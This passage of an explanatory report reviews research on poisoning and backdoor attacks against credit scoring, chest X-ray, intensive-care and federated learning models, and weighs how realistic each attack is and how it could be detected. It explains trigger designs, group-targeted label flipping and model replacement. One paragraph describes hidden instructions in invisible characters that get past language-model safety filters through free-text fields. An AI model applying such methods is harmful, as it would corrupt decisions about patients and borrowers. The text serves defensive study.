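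### Fairness attacks on German Credit

The most direct evidence on poisoning a credit model's fairness comes from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 people. Chan and Tong attacked four kinds of model trained on it, with gender as the protected attribute and a poisoning rate of 50%. The table compares their attack with the random anchoring attack of Mehrabi and colleagues. For random anchoring, it shows the most unfair result from 100 candidate sets of poisoned data.

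| Model | Chan and Tong: demographic parity gap | Chan and Tong: accuracy | Random anchoring: demographic parity gap | Random anchoring: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +78.2 points | −23.5 | +37.2 points | −6.5 |
| Decision tree | +63.7 points | −21.5 | −4.1 points | −10.0 |
| Naive Bayes | +27.3 points | −41.0 | +4.6 points | −6.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | +15.2 points | −18.5 | −8.3 points | −1.5 |

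The most worrying result for a lender is random anchoring against logistic regression, the traditional method for credit scorecards, because it caused the model to misclassify only 13 more of the 200 people in the test set. But this attack, like the others at a rate of 50%, needs more poisoned data than all but a few real attackers could supply.

The attack may also have harmed a different group from the one its description suggests. Chan and Tong call a group advantaged if label 1 is more common in it. In their German Credit data, about 30% of people have label 1, which matches the share of bad credit risks in the dataset, and the "advantaged" group has about as many people as there are women. If label 1 does mean bad credit, the attack taught the models to refuse women and approve men, though the gap is the same size either way.

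Poisoned training data can also distort the interest rate on a loan. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, attacked linear regression models trained on data that included loan assessments. Linear regression predicts a number, so a lender could use it to set an interest rate. The researchers tried to distort predictions in general, so their results don't show how much more one group might pay than another.

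### Backdoors in loan records

A loan record has fewer places to hide a backdoor trigger than an image, because it has a few dozen fields, many with an obvious valid range, instead of thousands of pixels. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested how much this protects a model. One of their datasets, LOAN, holds 589,000 loan records with 68 fields each. Unpoisoned models classified 66% to 67% of the records correctly, and the backdoors barely changed that figure.

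Their simplest trigger set one field to a value 10% beyond its normal range. Across the datasets and neural networks they tested, a poisoning rate of 3% was nearly always enough for the trigger to work on about 100% of inputs, even when it was placed in the least suitable field. Any lender that checks for impossible values would reject such a record. An earlier attack on the same loan data had the same weakness because it set six fields above their maximum values.

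A second trigger used only valid values. The attacker set the three most influential fields to their most common values, a combination that no clean record contained. This trigger also usually worked on nearly 100% of inputs, with up to 3% of the training data poisoned. Setting the fields to their lowest or highest valid values required poisoning 0.4% or less in almost every case, but such extreme values look more unusual.

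Tree-based models were no safer. On the loan data, both triggers worked on 100% of inputs at very low poisoning rates against XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and is popular for tabular data. This is probably because a tree divides records by a series of thresholds, so a few extra splits can isolate an unusual combination of values without affecting other records. The attack was less consistent against DeepFM, a type of neural network. With the valid-value trigger at a poisoning rate of 3%, the success rate ranged from 81% to 99% over five runs.

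Pleiter and colleagues also tested an attack that poisoned only records that already had the label they wanted, leaving the labels unchanged. On the loan data, this took about twice as much poisoned data. A fraud ring could in principle plant such a backdoor with loans it actually repays, and checking the labels would reveal no error. In this experiment, however, the trigger was again a value outside the valid range.

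In a dataset the size of LOAN, poisoning 3% of the records means poisoning about 17,700 loans, and 0.4% is about 2,400. A data supplier or an insider could alter that many records, but few fraud rings could obtain that many loans. The poisoned records would also share three values that occur together nowhere else, so a lender could find them by counting combinations of its most important fields.

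Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) designed a less conspicuous trigger in *CatBack*. They convert categories such as job type into numbers so that they can search for one small shift across all the fields at once. They then keep each result within the field's normal range and round the converted fields back to real categories. Because the shift is added to each person's own values, the poisoned records don't all look alike. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger worked on 94% to 100% of inputs to XGBoost, even when they had designed it on a different model. It also worked on Vertex AI, Google's commercial service for training models. None of their five datasets contains loans, but one covers bank marketing and another covers card fraud.

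They also tried the older valid-value trigger on their own data, at a rate of 2%. It worked on at least 93% of inputs in three of the five datasets, but did much worse on the other two. Depending on the model, it worked on 2% to 19% of inputs in the census income data and 24% to 99% in the bank marketing data. In the insurance study by Kühlem and colleagues, backdoors also worked well on one dataset and poorly on the other. A high success rate on one set of loan records is therefore weak evidence that the attack would work on another lender's data.

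Success rates can also mislead because some fields affect the model's decision even without a backdoor. A higher income makes repayment more likely, so an applicant who reports a higher one may win approval from a clean model. On a dataset of physics measurements in Pleiter and colleagues, the trigger values alone led an unpoisoned model to give the attacker's answer in most cases. A fair test would also report how often the trigger works on a clean model.

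Whoever uses the trigger must be able to put it into a real application. Kühlem and colleagues observe that a person can slightly misstate their own weight to a health insurer without raising suspicion, but a motor insurer can easily check the weight of a car. Loan applicants can choose the amount and purpose, and perhaps misstate their income slightly, but they can't choose what is in their credit bureau record. CatBack's shift can change any field, including age, so an attacker would probably need control of the software that prepares the applications.

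All these backdoors were built to work on anyone's record. An attacker who wanted to harm only one group would have to add correctly labelled examples from other groups, as the image and text attacks do. These studies don't test how well that works on loan records.

### Finding a group that has no field

Chan and Tong's models take gender as an input, but many lenders don't record race, partly because of fair-lending law. An attacker targeting a racial group would therefore have to define it by a proxy such as postcode, which will include some people from other groups and miss some members of the target group.

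The lender in the earlier example has 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority applicants, with approval rates of 60% and 54%. Suppose 500 of the minority applicants and 300 of the majority live in certain postcodes, where each group's approval rate is the same as elsewhere. An attack that lowers approval rates in those postcodes by 40 percentage points denies loans to 200 minority and 120 majority applicants who would otherwise have received them. The minority's approval rate falls to 34% and the majority's to 58.7%, so the disparate impact ratio drops from 0.90 to 0.58.

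The proxy misses half the minority, but the damage is still severe. Using a proxy makes the attack easier to notice, because the overall approval rate falls by 3.2 points, rather than the 2.0 points it would fall if the attacker could refuse only the same 200 people. But a lender that doesn't record race can't calculate the ratio, and might blame the fall on a weak local economy. This example only shows what a proxy could do, and the German Credit experiments didn't test one.

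Attackers may also target people with short credit histories. About 11% of US adults have no credit file or no score, and Black and Hispanic people are over-represented among them, according to Federal Reserve figures cited by Niewzwaag and colleagues. A lender has few records of past loans to such people, so an attacker could outnumber the genuine records with only a few poisoned ones.

### Models the lender does not train

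Some newer models for tabular data remove the delay between poisoning and harm. A *tabular foundation model* is trained in advance on a large number of mostly artificial tables. To assess a new applicant, it uses a set of labelled past cases to make a prediction immediately, without training on the lender's data. Data platforms can already run such models directly on a company's stored tables.

Alparslan (2026) tested two of these models in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*. The attacker copies the target person's record into the past cases and gives the copy the wrong outcome. One of the 30 datasets concerns credit, and each model read 2,400 past cases from it. The table shows how often the copies reversed a correct prediction, based on about 40 people per model.

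| Copies added | TabICL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 15% |
| 2 | 20% | 39% |
| 3 | 90% | 73% |
| 4 | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A single copy worked less well on the credit data than on most of the other datasets. Averaged over all 30 datasets, one copy reversed 53% of TabICL's predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. But even three copies make up only 0.125% of the past cases, and across the datasets the attack hardly changed performance on other people's records.

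Conventional models can have the same weakness after retraining. On average, one copy reversed 99% of predictions by a random forest, 52% by CatBoost (also a tree-based model) and 2% by logistic regression. These models used default settings, and Alparslan notes that stronger limits on how closely a model fits its data might reduce the effect.

The most likely attacker in Alparslan's study is an employee who records outcomes and also applies for a loan. The same access would let an employee harm other applicants by adding a few false defaults whenever someone from a certain group applies, then deleting them after the decision. The experiments tested attacks on one person at a time, so they don't show what would happen if copies for many people built up. An exact copy is easy to find before it is deleted. Afterwards, the lender can't reconstruct the decision without a log of the cases the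 model used.

A lender that used a large language model to decide on loans would depend on training data it had never seen, and could download a backdoor along with the model. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* gave language models 21 fields from each Lending Club loan and tested whether they could predict default. This shows research interest, but not how many lenders use language models to decide on loans. Zeng and colleagues also describe hidden instructions, written with invisible characters or look-alike letters, that can get past a language model's safety filters. An applicant could put these in a free-text field, which would not require any poisoning. Free text might also reveal a person's group through a name or a turn of phrase, so a backdoor could target that group even if the lender's tables leave the information out.

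A poisoned commercial credit score could affect every lender that buys it. FINOS lists credit references among the outside feeds that an attacker could compromise, but it cites no experiment or case, so how easily someone could poison a commercial score is unknown. The lender usually can't inspect the score's training data. It can compare scores with its own borrowers' repayments, but not for people it refused because of the score. The seller is better able to spot errors in the score because its data cover many lenders, and people refused by one may borrow from another and repay. This check becomes less effective as more lenders buy the same score, since they will tend to refuse the same people.

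## What could poisoning do to clinical imaging and other medical AI?

A hospital is more likely than a lender to discover its model's mistakes. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but a patient with an untreated illness may get worse and come back. Even then, the training data stays wrong until somebody corrects the label on the earlier scan. If nobody does, the next model will be trained to classify similar scans as healthy.

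### Unequal before any attack

Chest X-ray models miss disease more often in some groups than in others even when nobody has tampered with them. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained classifiers on three public collections totalling 707,626 images and measured how often the models labelled ill patients "no finding". In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three that records race and insurance, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. The error was often more frequent still in patients who belonged to two of these groups. For example, the models missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

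The same groups received fewer false alarms, so the models' errors leaned towards "healthy". Lower accuracy alone would have made both kinds of error more common for these patients. An attacker would produce the same pattern by changing disease labels to "no finding".

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that the labels are the cause. Software extracts them from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it works equally well for every group. Doctors also underdiagnose some of these patients. The pattern varies between hospitals. In a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which admits only patients with illnesses it is studying, the models missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80, although the estimate for the over-80s is based on 37 images.

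Newer models still underdiagnose some groups of patients more than others. *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) examines a model trained on X-rays paired with written text. On the MIMIC-CXR dataset, its underdiagnosis rates differed most between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. The rates were also markedly higher for some groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women.

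Chest X-ray models can infer a patient's group from the image, like the face classifiers that Jagielski and colleagues attacked. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which neural networks determined age and sex from such images, and a 2022 paper by Judy Gichoya and others reported that networks can also recognise race. An attacker can therefore corrupt the labels of one group and rely on the network to learn which patients the false labels apply to.

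### Teaching a model to miss pneumonia in one group

Kulkarni and colleagues tested this on 26,684 chest X-rays from the NIH collection that radiologists had checked for signs of pneumonia. They grouped the patients by sex, by five age bands and by the ten combinations of the two, which makes 17 groups. In each experiment they picked one group and changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its pneumonia labels to "no finding". They then trained five networks at each setting and tested them on 5,520 images with untouched labels.

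The attacker in this experiment never alters an image. He needs the labels and each patient's age and sex, which hospitals usually store in the image file. If age and sex are missing, he can predict them with his own model.

These percentages are shares of the group's pneumonia cases, so the attacker has to change a much smaller share of the training data. Patients aged 0 to 20 account for 1,244 of the 21,164 images used for training and validation. If a quarter of the 1,244 images showed pneumonia, flipping the labels on 75% of those cases would change about 233 records, a poisoning rate of 1.1% for the full set.

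The false negative rates appear only in graphs, but the appendix gives some differences between groups. With half of the youngest group's pneumonia labels flipped, the networks missed pneumonia in these patients 4 percentage points less often than in patients overall. With three quarters flipped, they missed it 5 points more often. Neither difference is statistically significant. But the group's own false negative rate rose significantly from no attack to 75% of labels flipped, while the rate for all patients did not change significantly.

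The AUROC, another common measure, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Within the youngest group, the AUROC did not differ significantly between no attack and an attack at a rate of 75%.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that a fraction p of the children whose X-rays look a certain way have pneumonia, and that the attacker flips a share r of the positive labels at random. Only about (1 − r)p of these children still have a pneumonia label, so a network that can tell children from adults learns to give them a score of about (1 − r)p. Every child's score shrinks in the same proportion, so the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same, but so does the hospital's cut-off for raising an alarm. With a cut-off of 0.3, a child who would have scored 0.8 scores 0.4 if the attacker flips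 half the positive labels, and the model still flags the case. If the attacker flips three quarters of them, the child scores 0.2 and the model misses the pneumonia.

This reasoning fails when the attacker flips every label, because the network then has no examples of pneumonia in children and can only apply what it learned from adults. With every label flipped, the AUROC fell to 0.05 below the figure for all patients.

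### How vulnerable is each group?

To compare groups, Kulkarni and colleagues define a vulnerability score, ν. They take the target group's false negative rate minus the rate for all patients, and fit a curve to show how this difference grows with the share of flipped labels:

difference ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−a − νr)).

Here a sets the starting level and ν the steepness. A positive ν means the target group's results worsen relative to everyone else's as r rises, and a larger ν means they worsen faster. The score does not measure how many more patients the model would miss. The formula also cannot match all the data, because its values always lie between 0 and 1, whereas the real difference can be negative, as it was for the youngest group at a rate of 50%.

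The researchers repeated the experiment with two other types of network. The table gives ν for the age groups.

| Age | Share of training images | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 | 3.07 | 3.37 |
| 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 | 1.82 | 2.47 |
| 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.65 |
| Over 80 | 1% | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

The oldest group has only 50 test images, so its scores are unreliable. Among the other age groups, patients under 20 were the most vulnerable in all three networks and those aged 40 to 60 were the least vulnerable. The results for sex were less consistent, with women having a higher score than men in DenseNet121 and a lower one in the other two networks.

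Under the paper's final definition of ν, a group's vulnerability is only weakly correlated with its size. The rank correlation is 0.34, with larger groups more vulnerable, and it is not statistically significant. Rose and colleagues likewise found that size did not predict vulnerability in their census data. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers had concluded that small groups were easier to attack. They had used a different score, which compared how quickly the target group's results and the overall results changed. By that score, smaller groups were much more vulnerable, with a rank correlation of −0.87 between vulnerability and size.

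A model's owner would notice an attack on a larger group more easily. When the researchers attacked the largest age group, patients aged 40 to 60, most of the significant changes within the group came with significant changes in the overall results.

### Spill-over and transfer

The attacks mostly harmed the groups they targeted, but some also harmed similar patients. According to slides by Kulkarni and colleagues, an attack on patients aged 60 to 80 also affected those over 80, and an attack on the youngest male patients also affected the youngest female patients. An attack on the youngest female patients affected only the males of that age. This last result could be chance, because there were only 137 test images of young female patients, and only some of those patients had pneumonia. But it suggests that an attacker who targets a very narrow group may miss it, because the network applies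 what it learns from one kind of chest to similar ones.

The researchers also tested the poisoned networks on X-rays from two other collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and the harm generally carried over. The attack on patients aged 60 to 80 still worked, even though they are a minority in the original data and a majority in the other two collections. A hospital that adopts a poisoned model may therefore have many more patients in the target group than the hospital that supplied the training data.

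Attacks on the youngest group did not carry over to CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which Kulkarni and colleagues explain by saying that these datasets contain no children. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues count about 1% of CheXpert images and 2% of MIMIC-CXR images as showing patients aged 0 to 20, but these patients may be 18 to 20, with chests that look like those of other young adults. In the tests, results for this group did resemble those for patients aged 20 to 40. The tests don't show that a children's hospital would be safe from such an attack, because nobody tested the poisoned model on children from anywhere else.

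### What "undetectable" means here

Kulkarni and colleagues call their attacks "undetectable" because they leave the model's overall performance nearly unchanged. But a hospital that compared each group's false negative rate before and after retraining on the poisoned data would have seen the rate rise in the youngest patients.

Even the claim about overall performance is stronger for some groups than for others. About 41% of the test images are of women. If women also account for about 41% of the pneumonia cases, a 10-point rise in their false negative rate would raise the overall rate by about 4 points. A statistical test could easily miss a change that size with only five networks trained at each setting, but a hospital monitoring the overall rate might notice it.

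Comparing groups with one another is less reliable than comparing a group with its own past results. When half of the youngest patients' pneumonia labels were flipped, their false negative rate was lower than that of patients overall, and when 75% were flipped, it was higher. The two rates must have been about equal somewhere in between, and an auditor who saw only the finished model would have found it fair. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that an attacker could aim for this point. They describe this as adding small amounts of bias, although for the youngest patients it would mean flipping more than half of the pneumonia labels.

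Checking the AUROC for each group would not have helped much either, for the reason given above. The choice of error rate also matters. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that their models had a higher false negative rate for young patients than for old ones, meaning that they wrongly cleared a larger share of the young patients who were ill. But among all the patients the models cleared, a smaller share of the young than of the old were ill, so by that measure the models favoured the young. This was because fewer young people are ill to begin with.

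A hospital that finds a raised rate still has to work out the cause. Labels on medical images are often wrong because radiologists disagree and labelling software misreads reports. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that existing defences against false labels are mostly designed for random errors, whereas the errors in this attack all run in one direction. An attacker who could alter the labelling software would not need to edit individual records, and the change might look like an ordinary bug.

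### Triggers in medical images

Researchers have also planted backdoors in medical image models. *Explainability Matters* (2021) describes experiments on a network that learned to recognise 14 diseases from 112,120 chest X-rays. The triggers ranged from a single pixel to a four-by-four-pixel square. A square that small is easy to overlook in an X-ray, and an attacker can make a trigger even less conspicuous by spreading it across the whole image.

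*FIBA* (2021) does this by treating an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a position, which largely determines the shapes in the picture, and a strength, or amplitude, which affects contrast and texture. The attacker takes an unrelated photograph, keeps the positions of the medical image's waves, and blends the two sets of amplitudes:

new amplitude = (1 − α) × medical image + α × photograph.

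The anatomy stays in place, and only the contrast shifts slightly. In one set of tests, the researchers tried three different photographs, and the trigger worked more than 99% of the time with each.

They also attacked a model that outlines kidneys and kidney tumours in scans. With α at 0.1, the trigger barely changed the kidney outlines, which overlapped with the true outlines by 93.8% without it and 93.5% with it. But it reduced the overlap for tumours from 56% to 31%. A radiologist who saw an accurate kidney outline might well trust the rest of the result, so an error confined to the tumour is more dangerous than a model that fails altogether.

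Other researchers have attacked large ready-made medical models. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024) describes an attack on MedCLIP, which links chest X-rays to text. One of its triggers is a patch at the bottom centre of the image, where it blends into the outline of the chest. BAPLe, an attack by Hanif and others, combines faint noise with marks of a kind common in medical images.

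These triggers work on anybody's image, like the ordinary backdoors that Xue and colleagues tested. To harm only one group, an attacker would also need extra, correctly labelled examples, as in the attacks on skin photographs. An attacker could instead use a mark that already occurs in images. If one hospital habitually puts a certain mark on its X-rays, a backdoor tied to that mark would harm that hospital's patients without anybody having to add a trigger. None of these papers tests this, but it is a reason to compare a model's error rates between hospitals as well as between demographic groups.

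Backdoors in medical AI are an established research field, but *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that hospital security teams still have few ready-made tools for finding them.

### A trigger made of missing measurements

An attacker can use the pattern of missing measurements in health records as a backdoor trigger, an option that images lack. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked models that predict whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital, in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*. The models use 17 measurements, such as blood pressure, arranged by hour over the first 48 hours in a grid of 816 cells. In a typical record, 57% of the cells are empty because the staff were busy or saw no need to measure.

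Developers fill an empty cell with the last known value or a standard one. They also give the model a second grid, called a *mask*, which marks each cell as measured or filled in. The mask improves predictions because you can often infer a good deal about a patient from what was measured. But an attacker can also use it as a trigger. He chooses a particular mask, deletes or fills in values in some training records until they match it, and reverses those patients' recorded outcomes. The model learns to associate the mask with the false outcome, and then predicts that outcome for any record with the same pattern of gaps, whatever the measurements are.

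A random mask would look odd to anyone familiar with intensive care records, so Joe and colleagues trained a neural network on real masks to generate a new one in the same style. Because real masks vary considerably, they compared pairs. In 45% of cases, a generated mask and a real one were more alike than the median pair of real masks.

At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the newer trigger worked on 98% of inputs to a simple linear model. The trigger in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021), which slightly altered the measurements themselves, needed a rate of 3% to work as often. The newer backdoor hardly affected predictions for ordinary records, except when an attack with a 5% poisoning rate taught the model to miss deaths. Only 13.5% of the training records were deaths, and poisoning so many of them left the model with too few genuine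 examples.

The researchers then tried to limit the attack to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. When they poisoned only those patients' records, the trigger also worked on lighter patients. The attack became more selective when they also added the trigger to some lighter patients' records, at a rate of 2.5%, and kept the true outcomes. The group-specific backdoors in images and text, published in 2023 and 2024, use the same technique. In the paper's graphs, most of the models ranked the heavier patients' risk worse than guessing would. The version that hid deaths affected the linear model and the simplest neural network less.

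Weight is a recorded measurement rather than a protected characteristic, but an attacker could use sex, age or type of insurance in the same way if the model can see or infer it.

The attack has two weaknesses. It depends on the mask, so a developer can largely defeat it by leaving the mask out of the model, though the model loses some accuracy. Also, all the poisoned records in an experiment share one mask. Two real patients are very unlikely to have identical gaps across 816 cells, so a search for duplicate masks should find the poisoned records, even if each mask looks natural. Joe and colleagues tested only whether the masks resemble real ones. An attacker could vary the mask from record to record, but varying masks would be harder for the model to learn.

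The trigger would also be hard to use at the bedside, because a nurse could skip a measurement but could hardly reproduce a set pattern of hundreds of gaps over two days. Someone who controls the software that passes records to the model could easily insert the pattern, and it would look like ordinary missing data.

### Language models, and a warning about hospital systems

Hospitals increasingly use language models to write notes and suggest treatments, and these raise the question of how much poison a very large model needs. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, published in a medical informatics journal in January 2026, give these figures:

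| Type of model | Poisoned examples | How often the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Language model for notes and diagnosis | 250–500 | 60–80% |
| Language model trained to follow instructions, for decision support | 100–250 | 60–75% |
| Convolutional network for medical images | 100–500 | 70–95% |

The labels in the first column describe how hospitals might use such models, but most of the experiments behind the figures were not medical. The first row comes from standard language datasets and the second from tests with artificial feedback. The third cites BadNets, the 2017 attack on general image classifiers, and lists mainly everyday photographs with "some" medical images. The figures are therefore good evidence that these types of model can learn a backdoor from a few hundred examples. They do not measure any hospital's system, and Abtahi and colleagues state that they did not attack one.

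Researchers have drawn eight hypothetical scenarios from 41 published studies. In one, an employee who rates a clinical language model's answers adds 100 to 200 false ratings to a few thousand genuine ones, and the model learns to favour a certain drug. In another, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. Software that writes up consultations adds these false accounts to the health records, which are then used to train the hospital's next models. The attacker doesn't need to break into any system, because the visits are real. The researchers estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000, at $100 to $400 a person.

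They rate their own confidence in each scenario. None of the eight is rated "high", which would require direct support from studies relevant to health care. Five are rated "medium" and three, including the one with paid patients, are rated "low". Their estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is expert judgement, and no one has measured how long it takes.

Abtahi and colleagues claim that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, usually 100 to 500, however large the training set. If they are right, collecting more data doesn't protect a hospital. The claim draws on a 2025 paper about language models by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and others. Abtahi and colleagues reason that a model that goes through its data three to five times is trained on 250 poisoned examples a total of 750 to 1,250 times, however much other data there is.

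This explanation makes sense for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because no clean record contains the trigger and so none contradicts the poisoned records. It does not carry over to an attack in which group membership is itself the signal, because the training set then holds many genuine records from the same group that contradict the poisoned ones. Abtahi and colleagues nevertheless open with a radiology model that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups because an insider added about 250 images to a million.

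Suppose that 6% of a million X-rays show patients under 20, as in the data that Kulkarni and colleagues used, and that a fifth of those patients have pneumonia. Then 250 false labels would affect about 2% of the group's 12,000 pneumonia cases. In the pneumonia experiment, the networks still missed the disease less often in this group than in patients overall when half of the group's pneumonia labels were false, which here would take 6,000 false labels. An insider with 250 images would have to target a much smaller group or use a trigger, which works only if somebody also puts it into the patients' later scans.

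## What changes when hospitals or banks train a model together?

When hospitals train a model together through federated learning, poisoned data from one hospital can affect the patients of every participant, instead of mostly harming its own. Hospitals take this risk because privacy laws restrict the movement of patient records. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* (Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues, 2023) describes sending the analysis to each institution instead and sharing only the results. Data protection law and commercial secrecy likewise stop banks from pooling their borrowers' files.

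### One round of training

The server sends the current model to each participant. Each one trains it on its own records and returns an *update*, a list of the changes it would make to the parameters. The server averages the updates, usually in proportion to each participant's number of records, and adds the result to the model:

new model = old model + Σ pᵢΔᵢ.

Here Δᵢ is participant i's update and pᵢ its share of all the records. The next round starts from the new model.

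Suppose five hospitals of equal size train a model to detect pneumonia. One parameter, now at 1.00, sets how strongly a shadow in the upper chest raises the pneumonia score. Four hospitals send changes of +0.08, +0.10, +0.10 and +0.12. The fifth, which wants the model to miss disease, sends −0.40. The average change is zero, so the parameter stays at 1.00.

The attacker can also choose where the parameter ends up. To push it down to 0.50, he sends −2.90, because (0.40 − 2.90) / 5 = −0.50. Late in training the honest updates shrink towards zero, so he only has to multiply the change he wants by five. This is *model replacement*, the method Furth and colleagues needed for their federated backdoor. A server can weaken this attack by *clipping*, which shrinks any update above a maximum size. With a limit of 0.20, the attacker's −0.40 becomes −0.20, and the parameter rises to 1.04 instead of staying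 at 1.00. However, he can send another such update in every round.

Suppose instead that the fifth hospital is an honest children's hospital. A healthy infant's thymus gland casts a shadow in the upper chest, so training on this hospital's patients would also lower the parameter, perhaps by the same 0.40. The server receives only the number, not the X-rays, so it can't distinguish this hospital from a malicious one. To protect patients' privacy, some federations also encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum. The server then can't identify which hospital sent the −0.40.

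### Three attacks that resemble honest training

Meerza and Liu (2024), in *EAB-FL*, hide bias in the parts of a neural network that its main task hardly uses. The malicious participant first trains the model normally. It then estimates how each of its records from the favoured group affects the model's performance on the target group, and keeps the most harmful ones. Next it traces predictions back through the network to score each neuron's *relevance*, or how much it contributes to the results for the favoured group. Finally it retrains on the harmful records, minimising

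loss on those records + γ × Σ(relevance × change²) + ρ × (distance from the normally trained model).

The second term penalizes changes to important neurons, and the third keeps the update close to one an honest participant would send. The weights γ and ρ set the strength of each term. The attacker falsifies no records, so checking the data would not reveal the attack.

On the CelebA face photographs, the attack raised the equal opportunity gap between men and women from 0.23 to 0.41 and lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%. With FairFed, the method that favours participants whose fairness gap is near the average, the gap was 0.16 without the attack and 0.31 with it. The number of attackers needed is unclear, because each participant's chance of being malicious is 10% in the table of results but 30% in the text for the same CelebA figures.

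The second attack comes from a participant who thinks fairness reduces accuracy too much. *PFATTACK* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how he can undo the fairness mechanism. He trains a second model on his own data without regard to fairness and compares its decisions with the shared model's. Suppose fair training has raised the share of non-white people the shared model predicts are high earners. He fine-tunes the shared model with less weight on non-white people who are high earners and more on those who aren't. Maximising unfairness instead would make the model rely too heavily on race and lose accuracy.

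The attacker then uses model replacement, which requires knowing his weight in the average. Fairness-aware servers change the weights every round and don't announce them, so he sends one poisoned model based on a guess. He works out his true weight from how far the shared model moves, then attacks again in the next round.

Gao and colleagues tested such an attack on jointly trained models, using 2022 US census survey data split by state among 51 participants. A single attacker widened the demographic parity gap under four combinations of fairness methods, and accuracy rose. Three rules designed to resist poisoning didn't stop the attack. The paper reports the sizes of these effects only in graphs. The attacker tries to restore the model that training without a fairness mechanism would have produced, so the possible harm depends on how biased the data already are.

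The third attack is the simplest. Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, take the usual penalty for unfairness and reverse its sign. The malicious participant minimises

ordinary loss − λ × (fairness gap),

where a larger λ produces more bias and is easier to notice. They report raising bias by "up to 90%" with one malicious participant out of ten. That figure comes from a dataset called KDD, where the demographic parity gap rose from 0.001 to 0.010. The change is 90% of the *final* gap. Measured in the usual way, against the starting gap, it is an increase of 900%, but the model still treated the groups almost equally. The attack did far more damage elsewhere:

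| Data and method of combining updates | Gap with 0, 1 and 2 attackers | Accuracy with 0, 1 and 2 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| KDD, FairTrade | 0.001, 0.010, 0.014 | 88%, 89%, 87% |
| Adult, FairTrade | 0.020, 0.049, 0.084 | 71%, 70%, 70% |
| Adult, ordinary average | 0.371, 0.443, 0.498 | 71%, 72%, 71% |
| Adult, ordinary average, participants with different populations | 0.314, 0.591, 0.986 | 72%, 60%, 50% |

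The third row is the most worrying for an owner who watches only accuracy. In the last row, the model decides almost entirely by group, but its accuracy also collapses. In FairTrade, participants train under a fairness constraint, and the system searches for a good compromise between fairness and accuracy. This kept the gap at 0.09 or below in every test.

Kasyap and colleagues also ran EAB-FL on Adult, with one attacker in ten and ordinary averaging. The demographic parity gap was 0.371, the same as without an attack. Meerza and Liu reported a rise from 0.27 to 0.44 on the same dataset, with twice the proportion of attackers and race as the sensitive attribute. The strength of EAB-FL evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

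### When the unusual hospital is honest

*Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outlying updates. The server can take the median of each parameter, or discard the highest and lowest values before averaging (the *trimmed mean*). A rule called Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. In the pneumonia example, the median is +0.10, so the attacker's −0.40 has almost no effect. If the −0.40 came from the children's hospital instead, it would have just as little effect, and the model would continue to misclassify healthy infants as sick.

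According to *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023), these rules assume that poisoned updates lie far from honest ones and that participants have similar data. The three attacks are designed to violate the first assumption, and hospitals whose patients differ violate the second. The rules still help in some cases. With two of Kasyap and colleagues' attackers on the Adult dataset, the gap reached 0.425 under the median, compared with 0.498 under the ordinary average.

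*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens to honest hospitals. It audits eight rules for combining updates. ("Byzantine" participants may send anything at all.) Most earlier tests had divided standard datasets among dozens of artificial participants. Malkani used three medical datasets that keep their real divisions, between four hospitals, six regions and six skin clinics respectively. With so few participants, some rules don't work at all. Krum, for example, needs at least five participants to guard against one attacker, so four hospitals can't use it.

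In the heart disease data, the most unusual updates came from a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients, 6% of the total. With no attacker, the median gave that hospital about half of an equal share of influence. When the median was weighted by hospital size, the Swiss hospital had no influence, and accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8%, compared with 63.0% under a size-weighted average.

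Small hospitals don't always lose out. When hospitals weren't weighted by size, the median raised accuracy at the worst-served heart hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%. In the skin data, the largest clinic sent the most unusual updates, and the median halved its influence and increased the smallest clinic's. These rules penalise whichever hospital differs most from the rest. Malkani compared hospitals, not demographic groups, so a minority would lose influence in this way only if its members were concentrated in a hospital whose updates stood out.

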